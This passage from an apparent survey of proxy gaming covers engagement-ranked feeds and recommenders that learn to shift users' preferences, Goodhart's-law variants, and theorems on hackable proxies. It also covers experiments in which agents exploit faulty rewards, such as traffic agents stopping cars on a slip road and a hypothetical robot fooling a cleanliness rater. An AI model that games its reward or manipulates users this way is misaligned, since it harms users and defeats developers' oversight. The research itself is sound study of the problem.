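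The companies published few measurements of what their changes achieved. Facebook told investors that new video recommendations and other quality changes had reduced time on the site by about 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day, in the last quarter of 2017. This suggests that it was willing to give up some engagement, but the drop preceded the News Feed announcement and does not show that anyone felt better. After YouTube stopped recommending what Goodrow called trashy, tabloid-style videos, watch time had fallen by half a per cent at three weeks but was higher than before at three months. Stray found no public evaluation of whether either company's new measures had improved users' well-being, and no record that either had consulted the people it meant to help.

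### An incentive to change the user

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by making users more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learning system will do the latter. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. Such changes can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. The paper focuses on changes that raise a system's score in a way its designers didn't intend.

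An ordinary learning algorithm may not learn to make its later predictions easier, because it responds only to the error in each prediction. Krueger and colleagues suspected that a second layer of optimization could change that. They used population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, copies of the best-performing fifth replace the worst fifth, and the program randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

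In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current and previous choices. Defecting gains half a point in the current round but loses a whole point in the next. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers set the learning algorithm to consider only the current reward, so it should have learned to defect. Without population-based training, it almost always did. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, apparently because selection favoured those that were already benefiting from their earlier cooperation. Another standard algorithm, Q-learning, kept cooperating in three of five runs even without population-based training.

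The researchers then simulated a news site. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network chooses the kind of article to put at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. Users always become more interested in the subject of the top article. They also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much that article interests them. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training, each with 20 networks, and compared them with matching trials that did not use this training. They selected networks only for accuracy in predicting clicks.

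Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and typically only one type remained after a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training above 60 per cent accuracy and less below it, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the effect. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner between copies of its environment so that it would not benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

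The experiment shows that the training method can affect how much a system exploits changes in its users, even when its objective stays the same. Because the researchers programmed the simulated users to change, the result doesn't establish that real feeds manipulate anyone. A similar selection might occur when a company tests several versions of a feed for weeks and keeps the one with the most engagement, since a version could win partly by gradually changing users.

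Krueger and colleagues want to remove a recommender's incentive to change people's preferences. They don't propose that it keep those preferences fixed, since people also change their minds because of good arguments. They point out that the same incentive can arise wherever developers train on human feedback.

### Evidence from users

Much of the early evidence on harm concerned social media in general. In *Facebook Use Predicts Declines in Subjective Well-Being in Young Adults*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2013) texted 82 people in Ann Arbor, Michigan, five times a day for two weeks, asking how they felt and how much they had used Facebook since the last message. The more they had used it, the worse they felt, after allowing for how they had felt before. Going from no use to the maximum predicted a mood about 8 points worse on a scale of 0 to 100. After the two weeks, people who had used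 Facebook more also had lower life satisfaction than their starting level would predict, although the group's average had risen slightly.

Feeling bad did not predict later Facebook use, which gives some reason to think that Facebook affected mood rather than the reverse. But loneliness did predict later use, and Kross and colleagues said that only experiments could establish the cause. They also measured Facebook use as a whole, so they couldn't separate the effect of the ranking from that of, say, seeing other people's holidays.

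*Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries* gives no evidence of a large general decline in well-being from 2008 to 2019, when average daily Facebook use among people aged 13 to 34 rose from 4 to 70 per cent. Life satisfaction stayed fairly stable, while positive and negative experiences both became slightly more common. National averages can hide harm to particular groups and can't isolate the effect of ranking.

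Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested ranking more directly by comparing two feeds for the same person. In February 2023 they collected the top ten tweets from each of 806 Twitter users' engagement-ranked feeds, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them. The table gives the difference that engagement ranking made, in standard deviations of the chronological tweets' ratings.

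| Participants' ratings | Engagement-ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness after reading | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

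Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets selected by the engagement-ranked feed. But they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. This is good evidence that engagement and users' stated preferences diverge on political tweets. However, it comes from a single point in time, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

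Lasting effects have been harder to find. In an experiment during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. Engagement fell, but they detected no change in political attitudes or polarization. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* why such a test might miss an effect. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned X users in the United States to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study.

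Among the roughly 1,200 people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed led some people to follow conservative activists. People who left the ranked feed kept following the same accounts, so turning off the algorithm did not remove its earlier influence. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

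This is evidence from a real platform that a feed can change its users. It doesn't show that the system benefited from changing them, the question Krueger and colleagues had studied. The experiment found no significant effect on well-being or on hostility between supporters of the two parties. The 2021 agenda's claim about addiction and lower well-being goes further than these ranking experiments support. But they compared one feed with another, so they would miss any harm that both feeds cause.

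### Ranking by something other than engagement

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed from people's stated preferences, using the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked ones, and they made readers happier. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The new feed was less hostile towards the reader's own side and about as hostile towards opponents. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility towards opponents without showing people more from their own side. A real platform chooses from far more than 20 tweets, so its results could differ.

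Companies seldom know what users say they want, because few people answer surveys or press a button to reject a recommendation. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop of 18 people from seven major platforms and several research institutions. It concludes that signals other than engagement could benefit both platforms and society. The obstacles include too little data, poor data and complicated trade-offs. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of what they watched over the past month and asking how satisfied they are with it. The answers would be more considered than clicks, but far fewer.

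Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive independent test so far in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Their browser extension altered people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned. A second did this and also demoted insults and outrage. A third added articles from reliable news organizations. The other two replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the parties or that a language model expected both sides to value.

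On average, the alternatives reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale of 0 to 100, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 points. The result is statistically significant but only modest evidence on its own, because the researchers tested ten main outcomes. It is more credible because a 2025 experiment that reranked X for ten days found a similar reduction of 2.1 points. The researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Most of that decline came from the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Demoting insults and outrage while promoting constructive posts reduced polarization without a significant decline in users' experiences.

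Engagement changed only slightly. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effects might be larger if a platform changed its mobile feeds as well. Stray, Baker and colleagues expect publishers to write more constructively if platforms reward it. Some might instead learn to write posts that merely score well with the classifier. The experiment couldn't test this, because too few people saw the altered feeds for publishers to have a reason to adapt.

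### Gaming or a conflict of interest

It is debatable whether engagement ranking involves gaming. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies maximize session length, engagement and return visits because they can sell that attention to advertisers. If the company's true objective is revenue, engagement may be a good proxy for it, and the system does what its designer wants. Users then suffer from a conflict of interest, like people who live near a polluting factory, and a better-specified objective would not help unless the company had a reason to adopt it. Even Hendrycks and colleagues discuss engagement under hard-to-specify objectives and unintended consequences, not under proxy gaming.

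But a company that chooses the metric doesn't directly choose the content. Rewarding replies, retweets and other responses was enough to make Twitter's ranking select angrier tweets. One of the videos that YouTube stopped recommending, "World's Worst Parents", had a thumbnail of a baby in a pot on a stove. YouTube's engineers had made watch time the goal, and the combination of publishers' choices and the recommender's optimization led to pictures like this. The robot arm that flipped its Lego block got a high score in a similarly unforeseen way, but the method here exploited people's weaknesses.

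Ranking by engagement may also hurt the company. YouTube's watch time eventually rose after it demoted the tabloid videos, and people spent more time on X under four of the five alternative rankings. If the existing feeds had already maximized engagement, these changes should have reduced it. Time spent is only a rough guide to revenue, but in these cases the companies' rankings seem to have served them less well than other rankings could have.

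The objection is stronger once a company knows what its feed promotes and leaves the feed unchanged because it makes money. An optimizer may have found the material, but the company has then chosen to keep promoting it. Outsiders can rarely tell when a company has made that choice, because platforms publish so few of their own experiments.

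## Why proxies fail when they are optimized

A boat-racing agent, a summarizer and a news feed are very different systems, but each scored well on a measure that had stopped tracking what people wanted. Since 2018 researchers have looked for explanations general enough to cover all three. Some have classified the ways a measure can diverge from a goal, and others have proved theorems about when optimization must do harm. The theorems apply more broadly than any collection of examples, but they depend on assumptions that real systems only partly meet.

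### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, imagine a regulator who cannot observe a goal G directly and so selects for a measure M, for instance by accepting only options that score above a threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing for M causes the statistical relationship between M and G to collapse. They distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants.

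Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates are usually less exceptional at basketball than they are in height. In the simplest model, the measured score M is the true value G plus noise, so an option with a high score probably has both a high true value and some luck. If G and the noise are both normally distributed around zero with equal variance, an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of only 2. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly harmless, because an option that scores 6 is still better on average than one that scores 4, and anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount the scores accordingly.

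In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to conditions where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for may predict damage well on ordinary days and badly in a hurricane. This failure is harder to anticipate than noise because it doesn't show up in data from ordinary days.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's own action breaks the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Someone might use a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and then build so many in one place that they slow the wind. A teacher might change students' grades, which raises the measure without teaching them anything. The robot that covers its lens does much the same. Gao and colleagues note that a reward model's bias towards long answers can also cause this kind of failure, because informative answers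 tend to be long but padding doesn't make an answer more informative.

In adversarial Goodhart, a proxy fails because someone with different goals exploits it. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to kill for the money.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together. The adversarial variant differs from the others because it is defined more by who causes the failure than by how it happens. The cobra breeders manipulated the measure, which is a causal effect, but another adversary might exploit noise or push a system into unfamiliar conditions.

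Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on the adversarial variant in their discussion of proxy gaming, though they do not name the four variants. Their examples include the cobras, students who take easy courses, and academics who chase citation counts. They also compare an agent that exploits a learned reward function with an attacker who fools an image classifier. That comparison fits the adversarial variant less well, because an agent in training need not have a goal that competes with the proxy. Its search may just lead it to situations where the proxy is inaccurate, which is the extremal variant.

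### Rare but enormous errors

Over-optimizing a measure can either do nothing for the goal or damage it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these cases the weak and strong Goodhart's laws. They prove that which one occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the measure's error, that is, on how likely very large errors are.

An invented example shows why the tail matters. A developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The answers' true quality is normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The score is correct for 999 answers in 1,000, but a fault adds a huge random amount to the remaining one. With ten answers, the fault seldom appears, and the chosen answer has an expected quality of 1.52. With 100 answers, expected quality rises to 2.27. With 1,000, it drops to 1.19,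 because there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one score is faulty, and a faulty score will be the highest. With 10,000, it is practically zero, the same as for an answer picked at random.

A test on a few hundred ordinary answers could easily miss a fault like this. The example also assumes that the fault affects good and bad answers equally often. If it affected mostly bad ones, hard optimization would do worse than choosing at random. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) accordingly does not assume that the goal and the error are independent.

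### What happens to the things a proxy omits

A proxy can also fail because it measures too little, even if what it does measure is accurate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of attributes, all of which a person values. Resources are limited, so past a certain point, getting more of one attribute means giving up some of another. A robot receives a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

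In the simplest case, someone must divide a budget of 10 between two attributes, a and b. The true value is √a + √b, so each additional unit of either attribute adds less than the one before. The proxy measure is a alone.

| a | b | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

A robot that starts at (1, 9) does good at first, because there is too little of a. After (5, 5), every further gain on the proxy does less good than the loss of b does harm, and the robot stops only when no b is left. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level, because the robot could convert anything above that level into something the proxy counts.

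As they point out, this needn't be a bad result. If the true value were 2a + b, putting the whole budget into a would be the best choice, and optimizing the incomplete proxy would lead to that choice. The damage in the table is also limited because b can't fall below zero.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any chosen level. First, for any level of value, the possible states that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Suitable diminishing returns are enough to meet this condition. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

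The result differs from the table if b can go negative. Suppose the true value is −e^(−a) − e^(−b), with the same budget of 10. At (5, 5), the true value is about −0.01, close to the theoretical maximum of zero. As the proxy rises only from 5 to 20, the true value falls to −1 at (10, 0), −148 at (15, −5) and about −22,000 at (20, −10).

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. The proxy includes two of these, revenue and engagement quality. Overall value rises for a while, levels off and then falls, and the same happens with any other pair. They calculated this from formulas they chose and did not measure any platform. The result also depends on the system optimizing a fixed proxy indefinitely. A company that checks its feed every week may stop optimizing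 well before the decline, or may miss the decline if nobody measures well-being.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" examines two solutions. One is for the robot to leave all the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when nobody has a list of those attributes. The other is for a person to keep revising the proxy. With 1 unit of a and 9 of b, an extra unit of a is worth about three times as much as an extra unit of b, so a proxy that counts only a is sensible. By the time there are 5 units of each, it no longer is, and the person has to change the proxy or switch the robot off. This works if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and doesn't interfere with the person's attempts to correct it. The result fits the Atari experiments with frozen reward models.

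In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) credit Neth with the objection that the model considers only proxies that ignore some attribute completely. Neth suggested also studying proxies that respond to every attribute but in a simplified way. Cross and colleagues find conditions under which such a proxy can be catastrophic too, meaning that unlimited optimization drives human value to its lowest possible level.

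Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that are right about nearly everything. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, which gives four possible settings. People rate three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but rates the crash at 1 will choose the crash. They prove that if people regard no state of a finite world as perfect, some catastrophic proxy will pass any test that tolerates an error about even a single state. But the theorem establishes only that such a proxy exists, not how likely training is to produce one, and an error that rates the worst state above all the others may be very unlikely.

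### When no misranking is acceptable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask what a proxy would have to be like to be completely safe to optimize. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total rewards that a policy π can expect under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

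J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy and a true reward function are unhackable if increasing the proxy reward never reduces the true reward, though the true reward may stay the same.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable because, although it gives no reward for the kitchen, it never ranks one clean room above two.

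That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60 per cent of the time and does nothing else, so it scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the attic half the time and always cleans the kitchen, so it scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, even though the second has the higher true reward.

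The main theorem generalizes this example to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a collection in which slightly changing the probability of any action in any policy gives another policy in the collection. Two reward functions on such a set are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or at least one of them gives every policy the same total reward. Outside that exception, a proxy that ranks any policies differently from the true objective is hackable.

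The result is so strong because a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which the total rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ even slightly, some small change to the policy raises one total and lowers the other, and any open set of policies contains such a change. The proof needs no special assumptions about how the environment works. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent the problem, because those sets also contain open sets.

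The definition is equally strong, however. A proxy fails if it misranks two policies even slightly, or if it misranks two that training would never reach. It also fails if it gives a low score to some very good behaviour. Skalse and colleagues find that last case much less worrying, since an agent learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to solve climate change. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and acknowledge that developers had usually avoided hacking in practice. The theorem also may not apply to large neural networks. A network with far fewer parameters than its environment has states can't adjust every probability separately, so the policies it can represent may not contain an open set.

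Useful unhackable proxies, which differ from the true reward but still distinguish between policies, exist more often when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues' second theorem stated that every finite set has such a proxy as long as at least two policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding a condition. If each policy's visit counts (how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less) are treated as a point in space, the points must not all lie on one line.

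A set of two policies shows why the condition is necessary. Two policies always lie on a line, and a proxy that distinguishes between them either agrees with the true reward's ranking or reverses it. With three policies that don't lie on a line, a proxy can treat two as equal and still rank the third correctly. The 2026 paper describes the omission as a minor oversight that does not affect the broader conclusions, and it gives a different proof of the theorem about open sets.

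The paper itself studies agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world, such as a simulator. The model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that performs better in reality. On any set of policies that contains an open set, this is again unavoidable unless the model ranks every policy correctly or ranks them all equally. This result lends some support to Krakovna and colleagues' decision to treat the walker that slid on phantom forces and the robot that flipped its Lego block as one problem. But the two failures differ, because the guarantee for finite sets of policies has no counterpart for models.

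The paper also limits how large the misranking can be. With rewards between 0 and 1, let δ be the largest error in the model's predictions of what happens next. A simple bound limits the misranking to about 100δ if the agent plans about 10 steps ahead, and about 10,000δ if it plans about 100 steps ahead. The actual misranking may be much smaller, but the increase in the limit agrees with the 2016 prediction by Amodei and colleagues that agents acting over long periods would cause worse problems.

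### Comparison with a reference policy

If almost every proxy is hackable, the label does little to help a developer choose a proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a weaker definition, based on the observation that designers choose a proxy because it seems to work for behaviour they can already imagine. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as everyone drives fairly normally.

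Their definition therefore requires a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it is positively correlated with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. The proxy is hackable if a policy that fully optimizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The definition excludes a reward function that is the opposite of what the designer wants, since that was never a reasonable proxy, and a proxy whose optimization brings only a mediocre improvement.

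With a budget of 10, whether optimizing *a* counts as reward hacking depends on the reference policy. If that policy divides the budget evenly, it achieves a value of 4.47, and optimizing *a* until *b* is gone reduces the value to 3.16, which counts as reward hacking. If the reference policy is wasteful and ends up at (2, 2), it achieves only 2.83, so the same final state of (10, 0) is an improvement, although it is still far from the best possible.

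Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments: the traffic simulation, a pandemic simulation, blood glucose monitoring, a language model with a learned reward, and a version of the tomato-watering gridworld. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and an agent that optimized the proxy without restraint did worse on the true reward than that policy. The language model's true score, as judged by a larger reward model, fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

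The definition also leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation, and measure gains over the reference policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ].

Here χ² measures how much more often the new policy reaches situations and actions that are rare under the reference policy. The formula doesn't apply if the new policy does something the reference policy never does. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² of 4, the true gain is at least 1. If the policy needs a χ² of 25 for the same proxy gain, the lower bound falls to −1.25, so a true gain is no longer guaranteed.

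This gives a theoretical reason for keeping a trained model close to its starting point, as developers of language models already do with the KL penalty. But that penalty compares the actions chosen in each situation, and small differences can accumulate. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the reference policy, yet it left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalized differences in the situations that the policy reached. With the χ² version of this penalty, the agents did better than the reference policy in all five environments. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

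These results use the best of several penalty strengths, which a developer who can't see the true reward would have to estimate. The gains were sometimes small. In the pandemic simulation, the true reward rose from −12.26 to −11.17, while an agent trained directly on the true reward reached −2.65. The approach also needs a reference policy worth staying close to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) addresses tasks that lack one by asking people to compare the agent's behaviour with that of a weaker reference policy and using their answers to learn a correction to the proxy.

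### More capable agents and sudden drops

Theorems about which proxies can fail do not show whether better agents will exploit them more often. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in four simulated environments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Agents controlled some of the cars in a traffic network, set the level of COVID-19 restrictions for a population modelled on that of Austin, Texas, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty proxies, trained agents of different sizes on each, and measured the true reward separately. The number of parameters varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment.

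| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall as agents grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | – |
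| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | – |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The third traffic proxy shows how a sudden fall happens. Small networks learned to let their cars join the motorway, which slightly slowed the traffic already there. Above a certain size, the networks stopped their cars on the slip road. Average speed rose because the cars on the motorway, which outnumbered the stopped ones, no longer had to slow down, but the people in the stopped cars never got to work. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition. A developer extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted it, so the researchers went on to test ways of detecting unusual behaviour.

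In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it meant restricting people before an outbreak was visible. The proxy did not include the political downside of these early restrictions.

Pan and colleagues also varied capabilities other than network size. Finer control over the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same, and more frequent testing for infections had a similar but smaller effect. In Riverraid, the proxy that underweighted smooth movement had caused no trouble in larger networks, but when agents trained on it for longer, the true reward first rose and then fell. A "No" in the table therefore applies only to network size.

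In most cases the proxy and the true reward remained positively correlated, even for trained agents that were hacking the reward. A developer could have found a high correlation and been wrongly reassured. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports early improvement followed by decline across a wide range of environments, so the pattern is probably not peculiar to these four.

The evidence that capability makes hacking worse is suggestive but mixed. In the other Riverraid test, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew more skilfully, so they survived longer and earned more of the game's points. Among language models, Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy exploited its reward model no more than a smaller one, and in Çağatan and Zhao's boat race only the weaker model went in circles. Extra capability seems to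 do most harm when the exploit is too difficult for small agents to find. Pan and colleagues also designed their proxies to be faulty, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

All of these experiments require someone to specify a true reward, and the glucose simulation shows how much the results depend on that choice. Pan and colleagues took the point of view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency room visit, the safer treatment cost more, so it counted as a failure. Laidlaw and colleagues made health the true objective and used a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin. Their true objective was close to the proxy that Pan and colleagues had treated as faulty. Most patients presumably care about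 both health and cost, and neither experiment lets researchers measure how far the chosen formula is from what patients want.

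## The 2021 statement: what "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" meant by proxy gaming

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss proxy gaming in only a few paragraphs of a section on alignment. They begin the section with companies whose goals conflict with the public interest, then consider what technical problems would remain if people resolved such conflicts and chose ideal goals.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" describes four kinds of problems with objectives. Some goals are hard to specify because values such as autonomy and good judgement are hard to define or measure. Even very long laws need people to interpret their spirit. Some goals are hard to optimize. What feels good now can lower a person's wellbeing later, so developers would have to judge a system over long periods, which leaves them fewer chances to test and improve it. Proxies can also be brittle, working only until they are put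 under strain. Finally, pursuing a proxy can produce a result that neither the agent nor the people who set the proxy intended.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" puts proxy gaming under the heading "Objective Proxies Can Be Brittle", together with value clarification. In proxy gaming, the pressure on a proxy comes from an optimizer, while value clarification deals with events that force people to reconsider what they want. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues ask how we should act if many people come to spend most of their time talking to compelling chatbots. A measure of wellbeing written today might not cover that case. They propose building AI systems that can reason about ethics, starting with one that scores well in the philosophy olympiad. Later systems might look for flaws in proxies that people have put into words.

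### Cobras, grades, citations and a boat

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" begins its passage on proxy gaming by claiming that objective proxies can be gamed "by optimizers and adversaries". It then gives four examples: the cobra bounties (which it sets in Delhi), students who take easier courses to raise their grade average, academics who put citation counts ahead of research impact, and the CoastRunners boat race.

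Of the four examples, only the boat race has a citation. Hendrycks and colleagues introduce the cobras with "as the story goes" and cite nothing for the students or the academics. The examples explain the idea well but are weak evidence for it. The optimizers in the first three are people, so a reader who knows nothing about reinforcement learning can understand the mechanism before reading about an agent that learned to do the same.

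None of the four examples is a clear case of an adversary. In an appendix, the paper describes an adversary as a person, system or force that aims to attack, subvert or deceive. A student who picks an easy course wants a high average and isn't trying to make grades meaningless. The boat-racing agent had no aim beyond its score. A spammer who rewrites a message until a filter lets it through would have been a better example.

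"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also adapts Goodhart's original wording, so that proxies collapse when optimizers put pressure on them. The pressure now comes from whoever tries to score well, rather than from the authority that uses the measure, as Goodhart had described it. This fits a learning agent better than a central bank, and it prepares for the argument that follows, in which the optimizer resembles an attacker.

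### A reward function as a target

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a neural network that has learned a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. A second network has to maximize that number. It can score higher by finding and exploiting any errors in the first network, much as an attacker searches for an image that a classifier will get wrong. The authors conclude that learned reward functions must become adversarially robust and that developers should regularly test them for loopholes.

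The two searches look similar when written out. An attacker starts with a picture x that has the correct label y, and looks for a change δ that makes the classifier f as wrong as possible:

maximize loss( f(x + δ), y ), with the size of δ below some limit.

An optimizer that faces a learned utility function looks for the state of the world s with the highest estimated value:

maximize Û(s) = U(s) + e(s).

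Here U(s) is the true value of the state, Û(s) is the network's estimate and e(s) is the network's error. The attacker wants the error itself. The optimizer only maximizes the estimate, but a point of error raises the estimate as much as a point of true value does, and is often easier to get.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network rates photographs of an office from 0 to 10 for cleanliness, and is wrong by no more than half a point on any photograph in its test set. A robot starts with an office that deserves a 3. An hour's cleaning would bring it to 8, and the network would rate it at most 8.5. The robot could instead lay out cleaning cloths in a pattern that was not in the training data, which the network happens to rate at 10 even though the office still deserves a 3. A robot that searches for the highest rating will choose the cloths. Testing did not reveal this error because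 the test set had no photographs of cloths laid out that way.

The authors give no formula for what robustness would achieve, but a short derivation shows it. Suppose the error never exceeds ε, in either direction, in any state that the optimizer can reach. Let ŝ be the state it chooses and s* the state that is really best. Then

U(ŝ) ≥ Û(ŝ) − ε ≥ Û(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because the optimizer chose ŝ for its highest estimate. If the office's best possible true value is 8 and no rating is off by more than 0.5, the robot will leave the office with a true value of at least 7. With the cloths available, the largest error is 7 points, so the guarantee is worthless. If the agent earns a separate rating at each of 100 steps, the errors can add up, and the possible loss grows from 2ε to 200ε.

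This kind of safety differs from the one that Skalse and colleagues later showed to be almost unattainable. Under their definition, the proxy can't misrank any two policies, however slightly. A robust utility function may misrank many states, but the optimizer can't lose much by relying on it. In a later post on the same problems, Hendrycks and a co-author write that the optimizer can be forced to pursue the real objective if gaming becomes difficult enough. They add that a value function with complete adversarial robustness should be safe to optimize.

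### Where the analogy is weaker

Most research on adversarial examples assumes an attacker who can make only small changes to an input, but a robot gaming a proxy can rearrange the whole room. Hendrycks and colleagues criticize this limit in their section on robustness. Malicious software need not resemble any harmless program as long as it gets past the detector, and someone who wants to evade a copyright filter can rotate the image. They therefore urge researchers to study attacks that people can see and attacks that the defender has not anticipated. A proxy needs this broader robustness to withstand gaming, and they describe it as fairly neglected even though robustness as a whole is a crowded field.

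An attacker who can only submit inputs and see the outputs may also be easier to stop than a learning agent, for example by limiting the number of attempts. A developer can't limit a learning agent in the same way, because it needs scores throughout training to learn.

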